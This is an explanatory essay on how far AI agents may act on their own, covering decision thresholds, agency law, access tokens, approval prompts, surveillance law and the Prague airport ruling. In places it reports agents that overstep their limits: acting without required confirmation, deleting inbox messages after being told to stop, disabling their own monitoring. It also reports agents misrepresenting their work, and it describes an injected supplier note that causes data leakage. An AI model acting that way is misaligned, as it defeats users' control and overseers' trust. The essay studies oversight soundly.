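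That default gives blanket permission for reading and requires individual permission only for certain actions. This split is sensible for a tool that waits for requests, since the user has usually just told it what to look for. But a proactive agent reads to find something to do, and much of what it reads comes from colleagues, customers and relatives who never agreed to this. The software must also judge each time what counts as "important" or "sensitive" under the setting.

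### How sure should an agent be before it acts?

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed a rule for this judgment in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test program, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, offer to help, or open the calendar and draft an appointment.

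Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting brings a benefit *B* if the user wants it and does harm *C* if not, both measured against doing nothing. The expected value of acting is:

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is above zero, so that acting beats staying silent, only when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a correct action gains *B* = 1 and a wrong one loses *C* = 4, as might be the case when the agent drafts a reply that the user can delete. The agent should then act only if it is more than 80% sure. If it would send the same reply to an important client, *C* might be 99, and it would have to be more than 99% sure. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore write the draft, which has an expected value of +0.5, but not send the reply, which has an expected value of −9. If staying silent would do harm, for instance because a refund deadline is about to pass, *B*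 is larger and the threshold falls.

Horvitz also included the option of asking the user. Suppose a question reduces the value to the user by 0.2 because it takes time and attention, whatever the answer, and the user always answers correctly. Asking is then worth *p* × *B* − 0.2, and the best choice depends on the agent's confidence as follows.

| Best choice | When *C* = 4 | When *C* = 99 |
|---|---|---|
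| Stay silent | Below 20% | Below 20% |
| Ask | 20% to 95% | 20% to 99.8% |
| Act without asking | Above 95% | Above 99.8% |

In the milder case, being able to ask the user raises the confidence an agent needs to act alone from 80% to 95%. In the riskier case, the agent should act without asking only if it would be wrong less than about once in 500 times.

Tang and colleagues generalize the rule to any number of options. If the value of each option is drawn as a line against *p*, the best option is the one with the highest line, and it changes only where two lines cross. Some options may never be best. With *C* = 4, for example, asking is never the best choice if the penalty for a question is more than 0.8. Their model also includes the value of waiting, since an agent that stays silent now can gather more evidence and step in later. Acting now may therefore be better than staying silent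 permanently but worse than waiting an hour.

The rule depends on accurate inputs. An agent that reports 90% confidence needs to be right nine times out of ten, but the feedback it learns from is one-sided. Users reject poor suggestions, but when the agent stays silent, it usually gets no feedback on whether they needed help. Users also rarely supply *B* and *C*, so the developer or the model has to guess them. Some of the harm may fall on other people, such as whoever receives a mistaken email.

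### Can a confident guess stand in for permission?

The main objection to acting on such estimates is that a confident guess about what someone wants is not permission. In one scenario that Oh and colleagues showed to volunteers, a user who takes a language class tells an agent to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder to the calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session and a reminder without asking and reports this afterwards. The slot was free and the guess was good, but the agent did not have the confirmation the user had required.

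Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, add that high confidence may itself mislead. An agent estimates probabilities within its own picture of the situation, so if that picture leaves out something important, the agent can be very sure and still have no good reason to act. Suppose a dot sees that its user's internet bill has gone up and is 99% sure the user would like a cheaper contract. If it doesn't know that the user is about to move abroad, it can't tell from the estimate that anything is missing. Acting early can also destroy the evidence of a mistake, because it changes the situation that would have revealed the mistake.

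Asking about everything also burdens the user. If each question subtracts 0.2, 40 questions a day cancel out the value of eight welcome actions. When the agent is 99% sure and *C* is 4, acting has an expected value of 0.95 and asking only 0.79. A user who has to decide every small matter gains little from having an agent, and may start approving requests without reading them. Silence can also leave the user worse off, since the user in OpenAI's example would otherwise never have claimed the $300. Kaur and colleagues do not oppose initiative. They argue that people often cannot ask for what they need because they haven't noticed the gap, and they cite workplace research suggesting that initiative does the most good where people have some discretion and mistakes are easy to correct.

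This reply is persuasive for small, reversible actions that the user has never ruled out. It does not help the agent in the language-class example, because the user had already weighed the inconvenience of being asked and accepted it.

Tang and colleagues' framework accommodates both arguments by recording permission separately from the task. A permission ledger lists what the agent may act on, for what purposes, in what ways and until when. The agent first uses the ledger to rule out every action the user has not authorized, then applies a separate limit to rule out those with too high a chance of severe harm. It compares the expected value of only the actions that remain, so no benefit, however large, can justify an unauthorized one. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask but not act.

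Only a verified event, such as the user giving, changing or withdrawing consent, can alter the ledger. If a user has accepted ten restaurant suggestions in a row, the agent may reasonably become more confident that the user will like the eleventh, but it has not gained permission to book a table.

This is a mathematical model, and a ledger would be harder to keep in a working product. An entry such as "manage my subscriptions" might or might not cover canceling one, so the agent would still have to interpret it. Even so, the separation helps distinguish an agent that misjudges what the user would like, which needs better estimates, from one that books the table without permission, which needs a firmer limit.

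In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had approved ("OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", ABC News, October 2026). The company had already canceled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, partly because the model had become worse at seeking authorization. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites The Wall Street Journal's account that the model went ahead with tasks without asking, sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done.

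### Authority in agency law

Courts have long had to decide what one person may do on another's behalf. In agency law, the person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, describes several ways an agent's act can bind the principal.

Express authority comes from what the principal tells the agent to do, such as "buy that TV". Implied authority covers what the agent reasonably needs to do to carry out the instruction, or reasonably understands the principal to want. If an employer asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Chicago, the assistant can normally book a hotel there without a separate instruction.

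Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager but privately forbids orders above $1,000. A supplier who accepts a $5,000 order without knowing about the limit can usually hold the company to it, because the company's own conduct made the manager look authorized. A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by accepting it afterwards, and the law treats the act as if the principal had authorized it from the start. Ratification generally binds a principal only if they knew the important facts.

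A proactive agent relies most on something like implied authority. The legal test is stricter than Horvitz's because the agent must reasonably believe, based on what the principal has said or done toward it, that the principal wants the act. Even an accurate prediction would not meet this test if it were based on the habits of millions of other customers. But the test is looser than the permission ledger. A principal who repeatedly lets similar acts pass without objecting may give the agent reason to believe that the next one is acceptable too, so the ten restaurant suggestions could help establish legal authority.

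Apparent authority and ratification concern what happens after an agent wrongly guesses what its user wants. A store that receives an order from a customer's account, paid for with their saved card, has some reason to think the customer approved it. A user who learns what happened and keeps the goods may have ratified the purchase. Honest reporting matters because a user whose agent misreports its actions does not know what they are accepting.

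These doctrines apply to software only by analogy, because the Restatement treats a computer program as its user's tool and not as a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, still lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A user could therefore owe money for something a dot chose to buy. It is less clear how a court would treat a purchase the software made because it misjudged its user's wishes.

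### What an access token leaves out

The services an agent uses do not check any of this. When someone connects an email account to an agent, the email provider typically issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request in place of a password. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, a token has a scope, which lists what its holder may do, and normally expires after a set time. The provider checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the request.

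Google, for example, has separate scopes for reading Gmail messages and for sending them, so a user can let an agent read without letting it reply. But an agent with permission to send can use the same token whether the user asked it to confirm a dental appointment or it decided by itself to write to the user's boss. The token doesn't show whether the user asked for a particular email. Similarly, the police officers who looked up former partners in Flock's records had valid logins, but those logins didn't authorize those searches.

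Tokens have one advantage over agency law because a provider checks them automatically before every request, while a court considers authority only after something has gone wrong. A narrow token can therefore prevent harm that a lawsuit could at best compensate. Signing in with a saved password removes some of this protection, because a website usually treats the session as the user's own and lets the agent do anything the user could.

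Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets software request permission for a specific action, such as paying a stated amount to a named account. The resulting access token matches the task more closely, but someone must be able to describe the action in advance. An agent that looks for its own tasks will often find one only after the user has granted the token, so it would have to request a new token or work under a broader rule.

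Withdrawing permission is also different from switching an agent off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes the mandate, the user's revocable grant of authority, from operational control, which belongs to whoever runs the agent. A customer can revoke the mandate while the agent is still running on the vendor's servers, and the agent may still hold working access tokens. Users who tell an agent to stop handling email are therefore safer if they also disconnect the account.

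### When people accept help they did not ask for

The best evidence on how people react to unrequested help from current agents comes from the study by Oh and colleagues. They asked 30 students and professionals who were familiar with AI agents to judge 14 written scenarios, four of which followed an agent over a week.

Timing made a large difference to whether participants accepted help. They accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with work the user was already doing. They accepted help prepared during the user's inactive hours 97.8% of the time, even though it would need correcting the next morning. When immediate help would take just ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk, 64.4% still preferred the agent to wait.

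Participants also cared whether the agent did more than the user wanted. When the quality of the work was equal, they chose the agent that respected the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after an agent overstepped or otherwise departed from those wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it respected them again. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 after a single lapse, even though participants rated the agent's latest behavior as entirely suitable.

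The participants were few, knew the technology well and were judging an imaginary week in someone else's life, so the exact percentages may not apply to people using their own agents. Still, the preference for waiting suggests an easy improvement, which is for the agent to prepare work overnight and present it in the morning. This avoids interrupting the user and lets them reject the work, so it depends much less on guessing correctly that they want help now.

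Current models are poor at this kind of waiting. The same researchers built a simulated test with ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, in which emails arrive, deadlines approach and a simulated user reacts to the agent's actions. Sometimes the right response is to do nothing, because the problem has already gone away. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and the software that runs them.

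Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for finding and completing useful work but only 51.7% for timing, which meant putting urgent work first and postponing tasks that competed with it. Every other model scored below 20% for timing. Opus 5 matched the user's preference about how far to go (preparing material, suggesting something or acting) only 52.4% of the time, and the others matched it between 39% and 51% of the time. Picking one of the three levels at random would match about a third of the time.

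The main tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores. Turning reasoning up to the highest setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9 but did little to improve its judgment of how far to go. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and newer models may do better. The software that runs the model also affects the results. Moving Opus 5 from one agent program to another raised its timing score by about 21 points but slightly worsened its match with users' preferences about how far to go.

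Developers could easily miss these faults if they let other AI models grade their agents. Two language models rated how much a user would trust each agent, and their ratings mostly followed the quality of its work. The models gave Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, although it went too far or not far enough in almost half the cases. The human participants had marked agents down sharply for a single lapse of that kind, even when the work was correct.

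## Do people who approve an agent's steps really decide?

An agent uses an approval prompt to ask a person to permit its next action. The prompt restores per-decision authorization during a task that the user may have started with one sentence or the agent may have started by itself. Clicking "approve" is a real decision only if the person would have refused a bad request, and in ordinary use nobody finds out whether they would.

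### How a prompt reverses the initiative

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, relied on these prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it asked before running a command or changing a file. In an agent like this, a prompt typically works as follows:

1. The agent picks an action, such as deleting a folder.
2. Software around the AI model checks the user's settings, which may already allow or forbid that action.
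3. If the settings don't cover it, the agent stops and shows the user the command or a short description.
4. The user refuses, permits the action once, or permits all actions of that kind from then on.
5. The agent carries on. After a refusal, it usually looks for another way to reach its goal.

An officer who runs a face search chooses theubject and the moment, and knows the reason. When an agent asks a user to approve a step, the agent has chosen the action and the moment, and the user is often busy with something else. The agent or its developer has also decided what the user sees, so the user has to find a reason to refuse mostly from information that the agent's own software supplies.

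That information is often incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run whatever code it contains. Another 80 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

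Even an accurate approval prompt can hide the problem with an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that, several steps earlier, the user forbade sending the full rows.

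Phone users faced a similar problem long before agents. Android once required people to accept a list of permissions before installing an app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of users paid attention to that list. Android later began asking when an app first needed a permission, so people could at least see what had prompted the request.

### Approval rates at Anthropic

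Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many users were clicking by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless and deserves approval.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those ten and 20 others for ordinary reasons, and so approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all the dangerous ones.

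The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they don't agree to everything. But users have more reason to disagree with a plan's approach than with a request to list the files in a folder. The 97% also excludes actions that users were no longer asked to approve. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

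Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users oversee the agent in interactive Claude Code sessions, among people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

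Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that they "don't intervene much more often". The share of turns interrupted nearly doubled with experience but stayed below one in ten. An automatically approved turn may also contain dozens of actions that a newcomer would have seen one at a time, so experienced users may intervene less often per action. Most interruptions were not obviously about safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

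Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when a deadline was close. An agent that learns from its user's past approvals could therefore infer a preference when the user was only tired.

### Tests with planted errors

The direct way to test whether people are deciding is to give them something they should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding exercise, during which a research company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

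In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how people review finished work. In that study, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect.

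| Experiment | Who was checking | What they should have stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with an ordinary prompt | Requests that broke the user's instructions | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | Actions beyond the task | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Hidden defects in finished code | 39% |

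The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but in each experiment people let through a large share of what they were there to stop. The lowest catch rate comes from the test most like ordinary use, with a single bad request among many good ones. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Developers protecting their own files might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automatic alternative.

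Yan's participants were more selective than one would guess from the total. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. The call was outside the task, but a traveler might welcome it, so some of these approvals were probably real decisions. Another group could set rules in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but still approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions that the agent asked about.

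One task in the programming experiment shows how checking goes wrong. The agent's code had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the supplied tests still passed. Someone could expose the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

In the tasks with hidden defects, participants did some checking of their own in 65 of 71 cases. But they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they saw the evidence without understanding what it meant. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

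Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time. Many read its plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also gave agents small tasks, which made close watching less necessary. Some were strict about important work, including one who said he approved "every single line" of code that would join a larger system.

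### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than anyone can read, so approving becomes a habit. People also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, which leaves them least prepared for the rare failures where their oversight matters most. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

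Their evidence about agents best supports the first part of this argument. It includes the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi helped analyze, and developers' own accounts of how dull supervision is. These show people taking shortcuts and feeling distant from code they didn't write, but they don't measure whether anyone's ability has declined. The drop within a session in Anthropic's experiment also fits the argument, but a night's sleep might reverse it.

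The claim about lasting damage rests mainly on research into other kinds of automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony" that operators who seldom control a process by hand must take over when the automation fails. Later studies found that people supervising automated systems lost track of what was happening or became bored. Mitchell and colleagues also cite newer work on doctors who use AI during colonoscopies and people who write essays with a chatbot. This evidence makes a decline among people who oversee agents plausible, but it can't show how large or lasting it would be.

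Dissanayake and colleagues offer a little evidence to the contrary. Participants who had used agents more were no worse at fixing hidden defects. After seeing how their first solutions had performed, participants also improved, fixing 51% of defects in the second round compared with 28% in the first. An afternoon of practice cannot rule out a decline over years, but the improvement suggests that people oversee agents better when they learn what they missed.

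Mitchell and colleagues expect some readers to reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while a person approving an agent's step must decide whether to let it act in the middle of a plan. That is harder, but it doesn't settle whether people can learn to cope with it. Their idea that training on approvals would make matters worse is still a hypothesis.

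### Two hundred prompts a day

Part of the problem is the time careful approval takes. A developer who receives 200 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes to answer them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. Approval would take more than 40% of that time, and the agent would be idle during it.

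People save time by reading less. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which would reduce the daily total to 26 minutes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with an ordinary prompt typically took 16 seconds to decide and approved 55% of unsafe requests. People with the most informative display took 33 seconds and approved 24%. At 200 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per decision would add nearly an hour, which few employers or users would accept when almost all the actions are harmless.

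### Asking less often and showing more

One remedy is to ask only about risky actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes requiring confirmation only for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. Anthropic has gone further with "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans since August 14. A separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary permission prompts.

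In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch, which a hurried person could easily have approved. It also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. That result doesn't show how often it would block harmless commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. With auto mode on, a model makes most of the decisions, and the user permits this by leaving the setting unchanged.

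The evidence so far doesn't suggest that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them, though this seems likely given how alert fatigue affects clinicians. For some of Yan's participants, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left them the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. Cutting 18 prompts to ten is a small reduction, so a larger one, such as from 200 to five, might have a different effect.

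It is clearer that better summaries help. Hossain and colleagues designed a display that repeats the user's original instruction word for word and shows the exact action, as recorded by a separate monitor rather than by the agent. It then states the combined effect of the steps so far, with links to the evidence. In the invoice example, the user would read that the attachment was built from the raw invoice rows.

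Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. A plain log of events in time order reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 33%, and the further drop to 24% with the new display could have been due to chance. People also became slightly less willing to approve harmless requests. The quality of the summary depends on the monitor behind it, which flagged 107 of 120 violations in a separate test.

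A clear summary can also reassure people too much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

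Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses. A reviewer might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers could add breaks and rotate the work. They could also plant known errors, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage X-rays, and give rest or retraining to anyone who misses them. Users may dislike the extra effort, and employers could easily start using the record of who missed what to judge staff.

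Planted errors might also need to be repeated often. In the programming experiment, participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Anthropic prefers that people watch agents and interrupt them. It argues that oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that laws should not require approval of every action. The approval experiments support its argument against mandatory approval better than its argument for relying on intervention. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers seldom watched, and some who tried to correct an agent partway through had to stop it and start again. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting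 messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

Interrupting works for actions that are slow or easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because an AI model classified the actions. At that rate, a day of 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones. A person could spend ten minutes on each of those and still save most of the 100 minutes, if the software can identify them.

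## Can one approval cover a whole stream of alerts or actions?

If a person checks only one or two of an agent's 200 actions in a day, a standing authorization has to cover the rest. Police who run live cameras need one too, since no judge can approve the scanning of each face. But a standing authorization can be so broad that the person who approves it has decided very little.

### What counts as one use under Article 5

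Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition, and other "real-time" remote biometric identification, in public places. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three exceptions:

- a targeted search for missing persons or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
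- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Solarczyk Krausová explains in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice* that police could use the first exception to look for a missing child but not for a witness. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can rely on any of the exceptions.

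Even then, "each use" needs prior authorization from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. (In London, by contrast, a senior police officer approves each deployment.) It is unclear what counts as one use of a camera that runs all day, which was also a problem with the failed New Orleans ordinance. The Act does not define "use". The European Commission interprets it in non-binding guidelines as covering any deployment after a system goes on the market, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, but this does not settle where one use ends and the next begins.

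One use seems to mean a deployment, in which particular cameras look for particular people for a stated time. The judge must be satisfied that the use stays within what is strictly necessary in its period, its area and the people it concerns. A limit on the period would make no sense if each face comparison were a use, because a comparison takes an instant. The reporting rules fit this reading, since regulators must tell the Commission how many authorization decisions judges made and what they decided, but the Act does not require a count of faces or alerts.

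Once the camera is on, a rule that appears to require per-decision authorization works as a standing authorization. The same approval covers every scan and alert within the limits, and those limits determine how much the judge has decided.

The limit on persons is the hardest to apply. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines make an exception for terrorist threats, where police may not yet know who the attacker is. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) objects that "targeted" is vague and could include people who are not formally suspects. A judge who receives a list of 30 names can ask why each person is on it, but approving a category such as "people wanted for robbery" leaves that question to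 whoever maintains the list.

Police can start without authorization in an urgent case if they request it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, limits this to cases where getting approval first was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge refuses, police must end the scanning at once and delete the data and results, though deletion cannot undo a stop they have already made. This is stricter than the 48-hour rule for retrospective searches, which does not require urgency. But a camera that 3,000 people pass each hour would scan 30,000 in ten hours, well before the deadline for asking a judge.

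Approval of a deployment does not cover what police do after an alert. The Future of Privacy Forum says the guidelines require two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Police must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it, so they consider whether the deployment is justified before the judge does.

### The Prague airport ruling

A court in Prague has already applied these limits. Czech police used live facial recognition at the city's Václav Havel Airport from 2018 until August 2025, according to *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, an article from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. No court had approved this use, although Article 5 required approval by the time it ended. After a change in Czech law, the system's administrator applied to the High Court in Prague in December 2025, and the court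 granted approval. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* calls this the first use of Article 5 in practice.

The fullest account of the ruling is epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), by an attorney and a legal trainee. The application divided the airport into two zones. One lies beyond the security or border checks, where fixed cameras and the cameras in automatic passport gates would compare faces with a police database. The other covers public areas, mainly the arrival and departure halls, where the system would identify people only in selected spots. The danovky.cz summary adds that the cameras do not cover places for resting or shopping.

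The court concluded that replacing the system with more physical checks and random inspections would intrude on travelers far more. It also noted that few people can see the results and that staff assess every match.

The court called the system targeted detection, as opposed to blanket recognition. "Targeted" describes whom police are looking for, but the cameras still have to compare the face of everyone who passes through the monitored spots. The summaries describe the people sought by category, such as suspects in serious crimes, missing persons and victims. Campaigners had objected to approval by category when the government proposed the new law. Trojánek, in *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic*, argued that letting a court approve "predefined categories of persons" would allow police to put virtually anyone in the database. Pitterlingová, in *Authorization of Biometric Identification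 CCTV Systems at Prague Airport*, describes the approved group as narrowly defined, but even with a narrow category, the police still decide who belongs in it.

The court treated the time limit as the key safeguard against permanent, routine use. When the permit expires, the administrator must apply again, and the court will assess what the system achieved and how it affected people. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that a permit may last up to 12 months. The actual period is secret, as are the number and position of the cameras, because disclosing them could reveal how the security services work. The judge knows these details, but the public cannot tell whether the permit is short or the cameras are confined to a few spots. Successive year-long permits could also make the system's use permanent in practice unless a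 judge is willing to refuse one. EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* reports that the system is running again.

### Setting an agent's terms in advance

The Prague permit covers a system that does one thing, whereas an agent that handles someone's correspondence does many things, and its user cannot list them all beforehand. For such agents, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes "anticipatory oversight", in which a person sets the terms before the agent acts, inspects the results and revises the terms.

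Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would gain little from having an agent. If she only looked at weekly totals, she could miss the things she cares about most. Instead, she writes an agenda with four kinds of content:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first when two conflict.
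- **Boundaries:** which actions, data and contacts are off limits, such as unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations:** the values and commitments that should guide the agent when no rule settles a case, such as her duty to supervise students.
- **Escalation conditions:** when the agent must hand a decision back, for instance because a request is unfamiliar or the stakes are high.

The considerations cover more than an ordinary list of permissions, which can allow the agent to decline meetings but not set how much a student's request should count against a journalist's. In the paper's example, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines in a week. But students tend to ask at short notice, when the slots are already taken, so it turns them down disproportionately often. The group leader would never have agreed to this pattern, which can't be seen in any single refusal.

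Suppose 100 people request meetings, 12 of them students, and the agent declines 10 of the students (83%) and 30 of the others (34%). If the group leader reads ten of the 40 refusals at random, she can expect to see two or three students, each refused with a sensible explanation. She needs a breakdown by type of person to notice the pattern. She can then add a commitment she had always held but never written down.

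Baum and colleagues describe four ways this process can fail. The table applies them to the group leader's agent.

| Failure | What might happen | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes that supervising students matters | The group leader |
| Translation | She writes it, but the software turns it into a rule to accept every student, even on the day of a funder's deadline | The software's provider |
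| Compliance | The software holds the right terms, but the agent forwards a confidential manuscript anyway | The software's provider |
| Inspection | Nobody notices the pattern of refusals | The group leader if she didn't look, the provider if the records are unusable |

Any of these failures could lead to the same complaint from a student. The paper's notion of "tracking" could help tell some of them apart. An agent tracks a reason if it would act differently when the reason changed. The group leader could add a sentence about students to the agenda and rerun last week's requests. If the agent now accepts more of them, the missing sentence was probably the problem. If nothing changes, the sentence isn't affecting the agent's decisions, and the fault is more likely in the software.

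She also owes an explanation to a student who lost out, even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this strict answerability. She took on the task of guarding against such harm when she deployed the agent, so she must be able to justify or excuse what happened. She deserves blame only if she can do neither. This is a moral claim and does not settle who would have to pay compensation.

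The paper is a work of philosophy, and nobody has tested whether people who write such agendas keep better control of their agents. Its standard is also demanding: users must be able to express their reasons to the agent, check its record against those reasons, and make revisions that reliably take effect. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably fall short, citing a study in which some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that organizations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can meet the standard. Most companies probably won't accept that, but inspecting an agent's record is nearly useless if the agent misreports its work.

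### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard announced in September 2025, puts a small part of such an agenda into a form that shops and banks can check. Its mandates are records that a user signs cryptographically so that any change can be detected. The original version handles a purchase differently depending on whether the buyer is there to approve it.

When the buyer is present, the agent assembles a cart and the shop confirms the items and the price. The buyer then signs a cart mandate for exactly that purchase, which is per-decision authorization.

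A buyer who wants concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, but may be asleep then, can sign an intent mandate beforehand. The mandate describes the purchase and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. If the agent finds an offer that fits, it can buy without asking again. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present, so they can treat an unattended purchase as riskier.

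Unlike an access token, a cart mandate shows that the user approved a particular purchase, and an intent mandate at least shows which rule the agent was supposed to follow. In a dispute, the buyer, the shop and the bank can all examine the same signed record.

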